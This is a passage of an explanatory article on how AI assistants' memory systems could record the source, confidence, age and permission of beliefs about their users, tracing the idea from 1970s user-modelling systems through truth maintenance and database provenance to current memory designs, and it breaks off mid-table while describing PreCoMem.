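# Tracking where an assistant's beliefs about its user came from

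## What does an assistant believe about its user, and on what grounds?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a prompt. On its own, such a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers have added memory. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, defines memory as the ability to keep information across interactions, organise it and recall it selectively. ChatGPT gained the feature in April 2024, according to *Dreaming*, an OpenAI post on the feature's development since then. A user who mentions a nut allergy in one chat can get recipes without peanuts in another.

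A system's user model is everything it holds to be true of one user. Part of the model is written down in a memory store, whose entries the system keeps between conversations and looks up as needed. The rest is unwritten and may not outlast a single reply. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Alice, who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. Alice has not described her job, her relationship with her manager or her health, yet a model can plausibly infer something about all three.

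### How a remark becomes an entry

Memory stores usually sit outside the model, and the system copies the relevant parts into the prompt. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls this external memory. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system in enough detail to follow a remark all the way through the system.

1. The user and the assistant talk. Mem0 works on pairs of messages, typically one from the user and the assistant's response.
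2. In extraction, Mem0 hands a language model the new pair, a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it. The model returns a list of candidate facts.
3. In consolidation, the conversation shrinks to short entries that have to make sense alone. Mem0 looks up the ten stored entries closest in meaning to each candidate, and the model picks one of four operations: add a new entry, update an old one, delete an old one that the candidate contradicts, or do nothing.
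4. The entry goes into a database together with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and allows search by similarity.
5. When the user writes again, perhaps weeks later, the system retrieves the entries that best match the new message.
6. It inserts those entries into the prompt, and the model writes its reply with them in view.

By the last step, the model has only the memory entry, not the conversation it came from. If the entry does not record whether the user said something, hinted at it or only asked a question, the model cannot determine which. Developers tune memory systems for brevity and speed, and *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that this tuning rewards dropping hedges (wording such as "probably" or "reportedly"), attributions and dates.

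ChatGPT now forms much of its picture of the user in the background. It uses a method OpenAI calls dreaming, which synthesises that picture from many past conversations without the user having to ask it to remember anything. This makes a belief harder to trace, because a single memory entry may draw on a dozen chats without restating any of them.

### Kinds of source

A *stated belief* is one that the user asserted, such as "I'm vegetarian". An *observed belief* records what the user did, without interpretation, such as "asked for vegetarian recipes twice". An *inferred belief* is a conclusion that the assistant drew from statements, observations or general knowledge. "The user is vegetarian" is an inferred belief if the assistant's only evidence is the two recipe requests.

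Monteiro and colleagues similarly distinguish two hops. The first extracts explicit facts from the user's messages, and the second derives further attributes from those facts. They use "memory" only for the output of the first hop. Real memory stores can mix the two. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined memory entries that ChatGPT had saved about real users and found that most, but not all, stayed close to the users' words. When one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the user could have been making a playlist for somebody else.

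Two further cases fit none of the three kinds. One is information from third parties and files. ChatGPT can draw on uploaded files and on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. If a cousin's email contains the line "now that you've gone veggie", someone other than the user has stated the belief. Similarly, an uploaded CV may belong to a friend who wants it proofread. Dash and colleagues encountered the opposite problem, in which an entry was probably correct but seemed unfounded. A user had uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The language model used as a judge had the message but not the file, and the entry had no pointer to the file, so the judge rated it as unsupported.

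The other case is text that the assistant produced itself. In another of Dash and colleagues' examples, a user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to "something more interesting", apparently for a piece of writing. The saved entry gives the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. Nothing in the request mentions fashion, so ChatGPT most likely supplied the job and then remembered it. Extraction of Mem0's type leaves the same door open, because the assistant's reply is half of every message pair. If the assistant writes "since you're vegetarian, try the lentils" and the user lets it pass, the next round of extraction has what looks like fresh support for the belief. Dash and colleagues suspect that older entries shape newer ones, because the wording of new entries matched the record much better once they counted earlier memories as part of it. (People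 who return to the same subjects would produce some of that match anyway.)

Data protection has an older classification. In 2014, Martin Abrams of the Information Accountability Foundation, a data-policy research group, sorted personal data by origin. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* reproduces his categories, with examples and how aware people typically are of each. The table below adds a last column with the kind of belief closest to each category.

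| Abrams's category | Example | Awareness | Nearest kind of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided | Registrations, social network postings | High | Stated |
| Observed | Website cookies, facial images from CCTV | Medium to low | Observed |
| Derived | Average purchase per visit | Medium to low | Observed or inferred |
| Inferred | Credit and fraud scores | Low | Inferred |

The fit is loose because Abrams was asking how aware people are that they are giving data away. Someone who types a request for a vegetarian lasagne recipe knows they are typing it, so for Abrams the request is provided data. But they haven't said anything about their own diet, so an assistant that treats the request as a stated belief has made a mistake.

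The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes derived data in *Big data, artificial intelligence, machine learning and data protection* (2017) as the product of simple operations on other data, whereas inferred data are based on probabilities and are therefore less certain. "Asked for vegetarian recipes twice" contains a count, so it is strictly derived. It still belongs with observed beliefs, because counting adds no claim about what the person is like.

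The OECD itself merges derived and inferred data and adds a category that Abrams lacks, *acquired* data, which an organisation gets from third parties. The cousin's email is close to acquired data. These distinctions already have some legal force. European data protection authorities have interpreted the right to move one's data to another provider as covering provided and observed data but not inferred data.

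### Two recipes and a sister

Writing about assistant memory often uses vegetarian users as an example. Chhikara and colleagues open with a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, and a system without memory then suggests chicken. OpenAI's post uses "I'm vegetarian" as its example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow. In both cases the user has said they are vegetarian, and storing "the user is vegetarian" loses very little.

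Another user never says they are vegetarian, but asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe on 3 March and a vegetarian curry recipe on 10 March. The assistant stores "the user is vegetarian". In April the user asks where to eat on a birthday, and the assistant suggests only vegetarian restaurants, without explaining why. In May the user mentions that they were cooking for a sister in March.

The remark doesn't change the observed belief, since the user did ask for those recipes. It removes the grounds for the inferred belief without showing that belief to be false, because a person who cooks vegetarian food for a sister may be vegetarian too. A system designed like Mem0 deletes an entry when new information contradicts it, but "The cooking was for my sister" does not contradict "the user is vegetarian". A model that compares only those two sentences could correctly keep both, and the restaurant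 suggestions would stay the same. The assistant might also infer from the remark that the sister is vegetarian, which is more likely than the old inference but is still something nobody has said.

The bare entry, "the user is vegetarian", contains nothing that points back to the two requests in March. Here is the same belief as a record:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Belief | The user is vegetarian |
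| Source | The assistant's inference from two recipe requests (3 and 10 March 2026) |
| Confidence | 0.6 |
| Date | 10 March 2026 |

Confidence here means the probability the system assigns to the belief being true, and the 0.6 is illustrative. The source line is the belief's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and how the assistant produced it. Once the remark about the sister arrives, a system with this record can look for beliefs that rest on the two requests and withdraw them, along with anything built on them. This is called retraction, and it can't be done from the bare sentence alone because the sentence doesn't record what the belief rests on.

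### Source, confidence, age and permission

The record leaves out a fourth property, permission, which covers what the assistant may do with the belief and whom it may share it with. The four properties vary independently, but it is easy to wrongly infer one from another, for instance by assuming that whatever a user stated must be certain.

Beliefs from the same source can differ in confidence. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that watches a person's computer activity and writes down propositions about them, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It can infer from a wedding invitation on the screen that the user is invited to a friend's wedding (1.0) and needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). A belief the user states can also be less certain than one the assistant infers. A user who says "I think I might be allergic to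 shellfish" is unsure, but someone who asks how to renew their own nursing licence is almost certainly a nurse.

Two assistants can hold the same belief with the same confidence but from different sources. Suppose both hold "the user is vegetarian" at 0.7, one because its user said half in jest "I'm basically vegetarian now", the other because of two recipe requests. They will recommend the same restaurants. But if the user then mentions that the recipes were for a sister, the second assistant should drop the belief, while the first should hardly change its confidence. A single number can't represent this difference, which seems the best reason to store the source even when the confidence figure is good.

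OpenAI's example of a belief that goes out of date is a user who says they are in Singapore and need dinner that night. The user stated this directly, and it was certain at the time. A month later it is wrong, though a name given in the same chat would still be right, so a date alone is not enough to determine how stale a belief is. Shaikh and colleagues add a decay factor to each proposition, with higher values for slower decay. Being a PhD student gets 1.0, and being in the middle of debugging a memory leak gets 0.6.

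An assistant's permission to use a belief can change even when the belief's truth, recency and source do not. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to follow the instruction "don't bring up Stan again", which doesn't alter any of these for what the assistant believes about Stan. ChatGPT's menu has a similar option, "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references without deleting the original source. Some of the ChatGPT users whom Monteiro and colleagues interviewed wanted a related control. They did not mind an accurate inference existing, but they wanted to restrict who else could use it.

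### The proposal, and why it might fail

The proposal is that an assistant should store each belief about its user with its source and a confidence level. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in AI agents, gives a fuller version. Each memory entry should record the type of source, the time, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced the entry, a confidence level and a history of updates. The store should also keep raw observations apart from extracted facts and inferred memories. The memory systems the survey reviews offer limited support for tracing where a memory came from.

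Some newer designs come closer. The system in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) gives each belief an epistemic status, a confidence, a provenance and links to whatever replaced it. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) separates facts locked to a source from inferences the system may revise. It also compares rival products and reports that Supermemory keeps the piece of text an entry came from, while Memobase deletes its sources.

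Such records can evidently be built, but it is less clear that they would help, because the model that writes the reply may ignore them. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) concludes that agents act on how confidently a memory is phrased, whatever its source, and that a passive tag has no effect. If that holds generally, an assistant with the label "inferred from two recipe requests" in its prompt would still recommend the vegetarian restaurants. The label may also be wrong, since the assistant would usually have to write it itself, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* ranks an agent's own report of its sources as the weakest kind of provenance evidence.

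The confidence figure may also be unreliable. A language model will give a number when asked how sure it is that the user is vegetarian, but 0.6 is meaningful only if about six in ten of the beliefs given 0.6 turn out to be true. This is hard to check outside a research study because few users will ever confirm or deny what an assistant has concluded about them.

The record also reveals more private information than the bare sentence, which discloses one thing about one person. The record includes what the user asked for and on which days, and after May it might well include the eating habits of a sister who never agreed to that. The user would also have more to delete. OpenAI already warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and a record that quotes its evidence would keep part of the chat as well.

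## How did earlier user-modelling systems record their evidence?

In the late 1970s, programs were already storing beliefs about their users with a source and a degree of certainty. The best-known early example is Grundy, a program that recommended novels, which Elaine Rich described in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). Kobsa's survey *Generic User Modeling Systems* (2001) traces the field to Rich and three researchers then working on dialogue.

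New users of Grundy described themselves in a few words. Some words triggered a stereotype, a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. For example, "athletic" triggered a sports-person stereotype, which predicted a taste for thrills and some tolerance of violence. Each prediction had a value for the strength of the trait and a rating for the confidence in that value. When Grundy copied a prediction into the user model, it added a justification that named the source stereotype.

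When a reader turned down a book, Grundy asked what was wrong with it and corrected that reader's model. It could also use the justification to find the stereotypes behind the bad guess and adjust them slightly, so the next athletic reader started from slightly different assumptions. Only the reader's opening words were stated beliefs. Grundy inferred nearly everything else, and could repair those inferences because it recorded which stereotype each had come from.

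### Definite and default beliefs in GUMS1

Rich wrote Grundy for one job, but Finin and Drager (1986), in *GUMS 1*, described a general system that any application could fill with its own stereotypes. Whoever writes a stereotype marks each fact or rule as definite or default. For example, it is definite that a programmer knows what a file is, but only a default that a programmer knows what a file directory is. When an application queries it about a user, GUMS1 returns true, assume(true), assume(false) or false. The values assume(true) and assume(false) mean that the answer depends on an assumption.

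Finin and Drager give a small stereotype for a program that has to decide which technical terms a user will follow:

1. By default, the user understands "ram".
2. By default, the user understands "rom" if they understand "ram".
3. The user definitely understands "pc" if they understand "ibmpc".
4. The user definitely does not understand "cpu".

The table gives the answers that follow from these rules, first for a new user and then after the application reports that this user does not understand "ram".

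| Term | New user | After the report about "ram" |
|---|---|---|
| ram | assume(true) | false |
| rom | assume(true) | assume(false) |
| pc | assume(false) | assume(false) |
| cpu | false | false |

GUMS1 looks for strong answers (true and false) before weak ones. The report about "ram" is strong, so GUMS1 finds it first and never reaches the default, which can safely stay in the database. The belief about "rom" has lost its only support, and GUMS1 normally assumes that whatever it can't prove is false, so it revises this dependent belief without deleting anything. If the user had turned out to understand "cpu", the report would have contradicted a definite fact. GUMS1 would then have dropped the stereotype and tried more general ones until one fitted the facts.

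This only works in one direction. In another of Finin and Drager's examples, users know about input/output redirection exactly when they know about both files and pipes, and by default they know about neither. When the application reports that a particular user knows about redirection, GUMS1 accepts this but still returns assume(false) for both files and pipes.

The four values would separate some cases that a bare memory entry does not distinguish. "I'm vegetarian" would be stored as a definite fact and return true, whereas a default rule about two recipe requests would return assume(true). But the application gets only the value, not the rule behind it. The remark about cooking for a sister contradicts nothing, so the answer would still be assume(true) unless whoever wrote the rule had considered guests.

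GUMS1 let rule writers deliberately drop a hedge with the predicate "assumed", which turns assume(true) into true. Finin and Drager use it to write a rule that a user who believes a screen editor may be available will certainly want one. An application that queries this conclusion gets no indication that it rests on an assumption. According to Kobsa, nobody ever used GUMS1 with an application, so the problem never arose in practice.

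### um keeps the evidence

In the early 1990s, several research groups built user modelling shells, which were reusable components similar to GUMS1. According to Kobsa, these shells often provided justifications for the system's assumptions. UMT, by Brajnik and Tasso, let the application classify incoming information as either a fixed premise or an assumption. UMT could later retract the assumptions, using a technique called truth maintenance. BGP-MS, which Kobsa developed with Wolfgang Pohl, stored assumptions about the user in formal logic and sorted them by type, such as what the user knows or wants. Designers could write rules for inferring one type of assumption from another.

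Judy Kay's um toolkit, from the University of Sydney, went furthest in keeping the evidence itself. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) describes its use in a set of coaching programs for a text editor and in a movie advisor. For each attribute of the user, um keeps a list of the evidence for and against. Every item on the list has a source, a time and one of five types. The table shows how each type could arise for the belief that a user knows the editor's search command.

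| Type of evidence in um | Example | Nearest kind of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user ran a search | Observed |
| Stereotype activation | The user is a programmer, and most programmers can search | Inferred |
| Rule invocation | The user knows a harder command, so a rule concludes that they know this one | Inferred |
| User input | The user said they know it | Stated |
| Told to the user | The coach explained the command | None |

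The last type is unusual. A coach's explanation of a command is some evidence that the user knows it, though weaker than the user having run it. In an AI assistant's memory, the same label could help keep the assistant's own remarks from being mistaken for fresh evidence about the user.

um's approach to storing evidence is called accretion. New evidence joins the list, and nothing on the list gives way to it. The system does not settle on a value when evidence arrives. Instead, a function called a resolver interprets the list when a program asks for the value. Kay's reason for working this way was explanation. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, writes that accretion lets an interface explain what it believes about a user in terms of the sources and how the system interpreted them.

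Personis, a later framework built on the same principles, makes the user model independent of any one application. Personis' *Introduction*, part of its documentation, describes two operations:

1. With *tell*, an application hands over a piece of evidence. Personis adds the time, the application's registered name and the type of evidence, and appends the item to the list for that attribute.
2. With *ask*, an application requests a value. A filter first removes any evidence this application may not see. A resolver then interprets what is left. The application can pick a resolver from those it has permission to use, or accept the default.

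Different resolvers can give different answers from the same list of evidence. For a user's location, one might return a room number, another "at work" and a third a latitude and longitude. Because Personis keeps old evidence, it can also answer historical questions, such as what location it would have given for the user on 1 May 2001. The filter can also enforce permissions, for example by making an email program's evidence available to a calendar but not to a shop.

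Here is what a Personis-style list would hold about the user's diet by the end of May:

| Date | Type | Evidence | Bearing on "the user is vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Observation | Asked for a vegetarian lasagne recipe | For |
| 10 March | Observation | Asked for a vegetarian curry recipe | For |
| May | User input | Said the cooking was for a sister | Neither for nor against |

A resolver that counts items would return "vegetarian" in both April and June, with two items for and none against. One that accepts only the user's own statements about their diet would return "unknown" throughout, which is a better answer for someone choosing a restaurant. To change its answer from "probably" in April to "unknown" in June, a resolver would have to be written to treat the May remark as an explanation of the March requests. Accretion therefore keeps the evidence needed for a correction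 but does not make the correction. Because the evidence is kept, a developer could write the better resolver in June and run it on everything recorded since March.

The Personis documentation tells developers to "Embrace inconsistency, multiple interpretations!" This is reasonable for a person's location but more awkward for an allergy, because two applications with different resolvers could give the same user opposite advice.

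### How sure is the system?

um stores evidence, but somebody still has to decide how much each item counts. Jameson (1996), in *Numerical Uncertainty Management in User and Student Modeling*, compares three families of methods by applying them to one problem. A help system wants to know how expert a user is in the UNIX operating system, on a scale of four levels. The user knows "more", which is a simple concept, and "rwho", which is a little harder. They don't know "fg", which is about as hard as "rwho".

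A Bayesian network represents each uncertain quantity as a node and each influence between quantities as a link with probabilities attached. To estimate a user's expertise, it starts from how common each level is among users. Knowing the command "more" raises the estimate only slightly, because most people know it. Knowing "rwho" raises it further and not knowing "fg" lowers it, so the estimate starts to settle near the middle.

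Dempster-Shafer theory treats each observation as the report of an unreliable witness. In Jameson's example, knowing the command "more" puts a weight of 0.7 on "any level but the lowest" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. If knowing "rwho" puts the same weight on the top two levels, the belief that the user is in one of them reaches 0.7, but neither level gets any belief of its own. The system has no grounds for choosing between them, and the theory doesn't require it to divide the belief. Defenders of the theory object that a Bayesian system with no information usually starts with equal probabilities, which look the same as a real belief that all the levels are equally common.

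Fuzzy logic works with vague terms such as "likely" and "somewhat unlikely". KNOME, the user modelling part of a UNIX help program from the 1980s, used nine such terms, numbered from −4 ("false") to +4 ("true"), to rate four levels of user expertise, and added or subtracted points as evidence came in. "Expert" started at 0. Knowing the command "more" added 2, and knowing "rwho" added another 2, bringing the rating to "true". KNOME then permanently set the other three levels to "false". Under KNOME's own rules, every expert knows "fg", but when the user turned out not to know it, the ratings did not change. Jameson points out that neither of the other methods would have ruled out "intermediate", which had fitted all the evidence up to then.

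Katharina Morik and Claus-Rainer Rollinger took another approach in a 1985 system that advised people looking for somewhere to live. They recorded each belief as a point in a square, with one coordinate for the evidence in its favour and one for the evidence against. A belief with no evidence and a belief with strong evidence on both sides are at opposite corners, although a single probability could be 0.5 for both. The difference matters for an assistant because it is worth asking users about their diet if they have said "I'm vegetarian" and then asked how to cook a steak, but not if they have never mentioned food.

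Murray's system, described in *An Endorsement-based Approach to Student Modeling for Planner-controlled Tutors*, weighs evidence without numbers. It stores the arguments for and against each belief about a student and sorts them by how reliable their evidence is. It then compares the sorted arguments to decide whether the belief counts as true, false or uncertain. Each belief can be traced back to the assessment data it came from.

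Bayesian networks have a property that suits the sister example particularly well. Jameson calls it explaining away: once one cause accounts for an observation, the observation stops being evidence for another cause. Suppose 10% of users are vegetarian and, independently, 5% are cooking for a vegetarian guest. Suppose also that either fact gives a 40% chance of two vegetarian recipe requests in a fortnight, and that without either the chance is 1%. (All of these figures are invented.) After the two requests, the probability that the user is vegetarian is

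0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.6.

When the user mentions the sister, the probability of a guest rises to 1. The requests are now equally likely whether or not the user is vegetarian, so the probability that the user is vegetarian drops back to 0.1. This is what it would have been without the requests, which is the result retraction should produce. But this works only if the designer included the guest as a possible cause, and nobody can list in advance every reason a person might ask for a recipe.

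The numbers were the weak point of all these methods. The designers of most of the systems Jameson reviewed had apparently set them by intuition. He advises against taking precise outputs literally unless someone has demonstrated the system's accuracy, a property now called calibration. He still thinks rough numbers are worth having, because they make designers consider complications they would otherwise miss and can be replaced with better ones later. Fuzzy logic has the same problem, because the program still has to convert a term like "quite important" into a number.

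Some designers also deliberately discarded uncertainty. Carberry's 1990 system inferred students' goals from their questions. After tentatively attributing a goal to a student, it treated that goal as certain when inferring broader ones. Carberry defended this by arguing that people reason the same way, which may make the system's conclusions easier to explain. Jameson notes that it also prevents anyone from working out how confident the system should be at the end of a chain of inferences.

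### When users could look inside

Kay wanted user models to be scrutable, meaning that a person who made the effort could understand them. In a 2001 article, she imagines Jane, who reads a personalised electronic newspaper and wants to know why it infers that she likes Flipper movies. The evidence could be that she rated several of them highly and ordered some from an online service that passed the information on. Jane will remember the ratings but may not have known that the service shared her orders. Kay's main argument for letting users see this evidence is that people should feel in control, though she also cites a 1995 European directive that entitled people to available information about the source of their data.

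There was less evidence on what happens when users do look at their models. Kay reports in the um paper that the viewing tools help users ensure their models are correct. She also reports that, in experiments with the text-editor coaches, the user model was associated with users learning more. This association is weak support, since people who are keen to learn an editor may also be more interested in their user model. A coach can also be useful even if some beliefs in its model are wrong.

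From the early 1990s, education researchers took the idea further by letting students inspect and perhaps change a tutoring program's model of them. In Mr Collins, a program for learners of Portuguese by Susan Bull, Helen Pain and Paul Brna, the model held two confidence figures for each grammar rule, one from the program and one from the student. Where the figures differed, the student could dispute the program's figure. Keeping both makes sense because students often misjudge what they know. Users are a much better authority on whether they are vegetarian, so how far a stated belief should outrank an inferred one depends on what the belief is about.

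### Why online shops did without it

As far as Kobsa could tell, BGP-MS was the only academic shell that anyone used outside the institution that developed it, and even for BGP-MS he found few reports of extensive use. Designers had mostly chosen the shells' features by intuition and from their own earlier work on dialogue systems and tutoring programs, which needed complex reasoning about what a user believed. When the field moved to personalised websites in the mid-1990s, much of that reasoning became redundant.

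Web shops had different needs, and by 2000 companies were advertising about 50 tools for web personalisation. Most of the tools then current went straight from what customers did to what the site showed them. Group Lens, for example, used customers' ratings, the products they had looked at or put in their carts, and their past purchases to predict what else they would like, by comparing them with similar customers. Kobsa gives a good reason for this method, which is that nobody can work out a person's taste in music or clothes by step-by-step reasoning, but the choices of similar people predict it quite well.

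When a customer buys two vegetarian cookbooks, a shop that works from purchase histories recommends what other buyers of those books bought. It never stores the belief that the customer is vegetarian, so there is no belief to trace to a source or retract. If the customer explains that the books were for a sister, there is nothing to correct, because the only record is the purchase history, which is accurate.

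The new tools also had to adapt within a user's first visit, cope with sudden surges of traffic and survive a server failure. The academic systems had ignored these demands, and Kobsa rates the older shells very poorly on such points. An evidence list that a resolver has to reread at every request may not suit a busy shop.

Kobsa did see a drawback in a shop storing only behaviour, because explicit assumptions about a user can serve purposes other than the one for which the system recorded them. A bookshop may not need that reuse, but for an assistant that has to suggest recipes in March and a restaurant in April, it is most of the reason to have a memory. Among the academic ideas that did reach commercial products, Kobsa singles out stereotypes and the central server, and does not mention lists of evidence.

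## How can a stored belief be tied to its source?

um's lists attach evidence to a belief, but they don't record how the items combine to support it or what else the system concluded from it. An assistant needs to know both when some of the evidence fails. Researchers in automated reasoning and databases have worked out methods for this. Their methods assume that a system can report how it reached each conclusion, which is difficult when a language model does the reasoning.

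Some labels make the vegetarian example easier to follow:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m1 | The request for a vegetarian lasagne recipe, 3 March |
| m2 | The request for a vegetarian curry recipe, 10 March |
| m3 | A question about train times, also 10 March |
| r | The inference step from a recipe request to the user's diet |
| V | The belief "the user is vegetarian" |
| m4 | The request for a birthday restaurant, April |
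| m5 | The remark that the cooking was for a sister, May |

### A vocabulary for derivations

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* in 2013 as a general vocabulary for describing provenance. It has three basic types. An entity is any thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

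Suppose that a consolidation run on 10 March reads m1, m2 and m3 and writes V. PROV would describe it like this:

| PROV relation | In the example |
|---|---|
| Usage | The run read m1, m2 and m3 |
| Generation | The run produced V |
| Association | The language model carried out the run |
| Attribution | The user wrote m1, m2 and m3 |
| Derivation | V came from m1 and from m2 |

PROV separates usage from derivation because an activity can use something that has no effect on the result. W3C's example is a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, V does not derive from the question about train times, even though the model read that question in the same prompt. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place.

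Some derivations have a more specific type. A quotation repeats some or all of the original, so if a user writes "I'm vegetarian" and the memory store keeps those words, the entry is a quotation. A revision keeps substantial content from an earlier version, as when the assistant adds to the entry that the user also avoids eggs. V is neither, so the quotation label alone would distinguish a belief the user stated from V. PROV also allows provenance records to have their own provenance, which is useful because the claim that V derives from m1 might come from a program's log or from the language model's own account, and the log is more trustworthy.

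PROV can also record that an entity is no longer valid, such as a "buy one beer, get one free" offer when happy hour ends. An assistant could record in May that it had invalidated V because of m5. But PROV has no procedure for working out what else to invalidate, so the restaurant suggestion would stay until something else removed it. The two derivation links from V are also the same whether either request was enough by itself or the assistant needed both.

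### Withdrawing a belief when its grounds fail

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) gives a procedure for withdrawing conclusions. A reasoning program reports each conclusion with a justification, and the truth maintenance system uses these justifications to work out what the program should currently believe. Each justification has an in-list and an out-list, and is valid when the program believes everything on the in-list and nothing on the out-list. A belief with at least one valid justification is "in", and any other is "out". A belief that is out may still be true, but the program has no grounds for it.

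The out-list allows conclusions of the form "assume this unless there is evidence to the contrary", which suits the sister example. Let E be the belief that the requests were for somebody else. V then has two justifications:

1. m1 is in and E is out.
2. m2 is in and E is out.

In April nothing supports E, so V and the restaurant suggestion that rests on it are in. In May, m5 justifies E, so both justifications for V fail. V and the suggestion go out, while the two requests stay in. If the user later explains that the remark about the sister was a joke, E goes out again and V comes back in without the program repeating the inference.

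As with the vegetarian guest in the Bayesian network, a designer has to think of E in advance.

Truth maintenance systems also have to guard against circular support. This arises if an assistant stores its own reply, "since you're vegetarian, try the lentils", as evidence for V, because the reply already depends on V. When the recipe requests stop counting as evidence in May, a careless procedure would keep V because the reply supports it, and keep the reply because V supports it. A sound procedure first removes everything that depends on those requests, then looks for other support, and restores V only if that support does not itself depend on V.

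Doyle's system maintains a single consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer argued in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) that this is awkward for tasks such as diagnosing a faulty circuit, because the program has to compare conflicting assumptions about which components work. His version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. V's label contains {m1, r} and {m2, r}, and the label of the restaurant suggestion contains {m1, r, m4} and {m2, r, m4}. The system can tell whether V would still hold without r by checking whether any of V's sets lacks r. Both sets contain r, so V would not hold without it.

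De Kleer's system records a contradiction as a nogood, a set of assumptions that cannot all be true. After the remark about the sister, the assistant could record {r, m5} as a nogood. Since the user did make the remark, the assistant has to drop r, and therefore V. Beliefs that don't depend on r remain usable even if the memory store contains other unresolved conflicts. The labels can grow long, because n assumptions can form 2ⁿ sets, but this should rarely matter for a belief that depends on only a few messages.

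### Alternative and joint support

Database researchers developed a similar notation for a different purpose. A query can combine rows from several tables, and people may want to know which rows an answer came from. An established method was to list those rows, but *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) gives an example in which a list is not enough. Two answers have the same list, rows A and B, but the query can produce the first answer from A alone and the second from B alone. Someone who stops trusting A should drop the first answer and keep the second, but the lists don't show which answer depends on A.

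Green and colleagues instead write provenance as a formula. Addition joins alternative ways to derive an answer, and multiplication joins the things that a single derivation needs. The first answer has the formula 2A² + AB, so it can be derived in three ways, two that use A twice and one that uses both A and B. The second has 2B² + AB. These formulas form a semiring, a set of values that can be added and multiplied in much the usual way but not necessarily subtracted.

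The same formula has several uses, depending on the values put into it. If each kept row is given 1 and each dropped row 0, a result of 0 means that the answer has lost all its support. If each row is given its number of copies in the table, the result is the number of copies of the answer. For example, five copies of A and one of B give 2 × 25 + 5 = 55. Green and colleagues were working on a system for sharing data between organisations, where they wanted to base trust on provenance and carry deletions through to derived data.

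If either recipe request was enough for the assistant to conclude that the user is vegetarian, the formulas for the running example are:

V = m1·r + m2·r

Restaurant suggestion = V·m4 = m1·r·m4 + m2·r·m4

To withdraw something, the system sets it to zero:

| Event | Set to zero | V | Restaurant suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user deletes the lasagne request | m1 | Stands, as m2·r | Stands, as m2·r·m4 |
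| The assistant rejects the inference | r | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| The user deletes the restaurant request | m4 | Stands | Withdrawn |

Deleting a message therefore has a different effect from rejecting an inference. A user who deletes the lasagne request may expect the assistant to forget about their diet, but the curry request still supports V. Rejecting r is the right response to the remark about the sister, because it removes V and the suggestion but keeps both observed beliefs.

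The formula has to match the reasoning the assistant actually used. If the assistant treated the first request as a one-off and drew its conclusion only after the second, then V = m1·m2·r, and deleting m1 removes V after all. If the user had said only that the lasagne was for a sister, setting r to zero would wrongly cancel the inference from the curry as well. The assistant would need a separate step for each request, giving V = m1·r1 + m2·r2, so that the remark removes only the first term.

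Separate steps also affect how confidence changes when a request is removed. If both requests share a step r that is right with probability 0.6, confidence in V is 0.6 with two requests and still 0.6 with one. If the requests instead use independent steps r1 and r2, each right with probability 0.37, confidence is 1 − 0.63² ≈ 0.6 with two requests and 0.37 with one, which is more sensible. But the two steps are not really independent, because a vegetarian sister would explain both requests.

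The formula also cannot represent m5. Green and colleagues' method covers queries that combine and select data, but it has no equivalent of Doyle's out-list for exceptions. The method shows what follows from rejecting r, but something else has to read the remark and decide to reject r.

### What current memory systems record

*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Evaluation of LLM Memory Retrieval* (Flynt, 2026) describes Tenure, which selects beliefs and adds them to the prompt before the prompt reaches the model. Tenure records whether each belief is stated, inferred or exploratory, and stores this separately from the belief's confidence and provenance. When a new belief supersedes an old one, Tenure keeps the old one for inspection but stops retrieving it.

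Every belief in Tenure must include an instruction for how it should affect future replies. If the extraction step can't produce one, Tenure doesn't store the belief. This keeps out trivia, but it may also keep out observed beliefs such as "asked for vegetarian recipes twice", which have no obvious instruction. Tenure also condenses lasting preferences, which can include inferred ones, into a short summary. The summary replaces the individual records in the prompt, so the label "inferred" could disappear before the model replies.

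PreCoMem uses two labels, fact and hypothesis. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, give each belief a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and adjust it according to how surprising each new message is. The surprise score combines how far the message is from the retrieved beliefs in meaning with how strongly it contradicts them. PreCoMem lowers the score when the search finds no clear match, then chooses one of three updates:

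| Surprise score | Update | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | Maintain | Raises *w* to *w* + η(1 − *w*), where η is the strength of the new support |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Profile | Adds a hypothesis, with a weight of 0.50–0.59 for an inference or 0.60–0.70 for something the user said or did |
| Above 0.6 | Correct | Adds a new fact with a weight of 0.85 and reduces the weights of the beliefs it contradicts |

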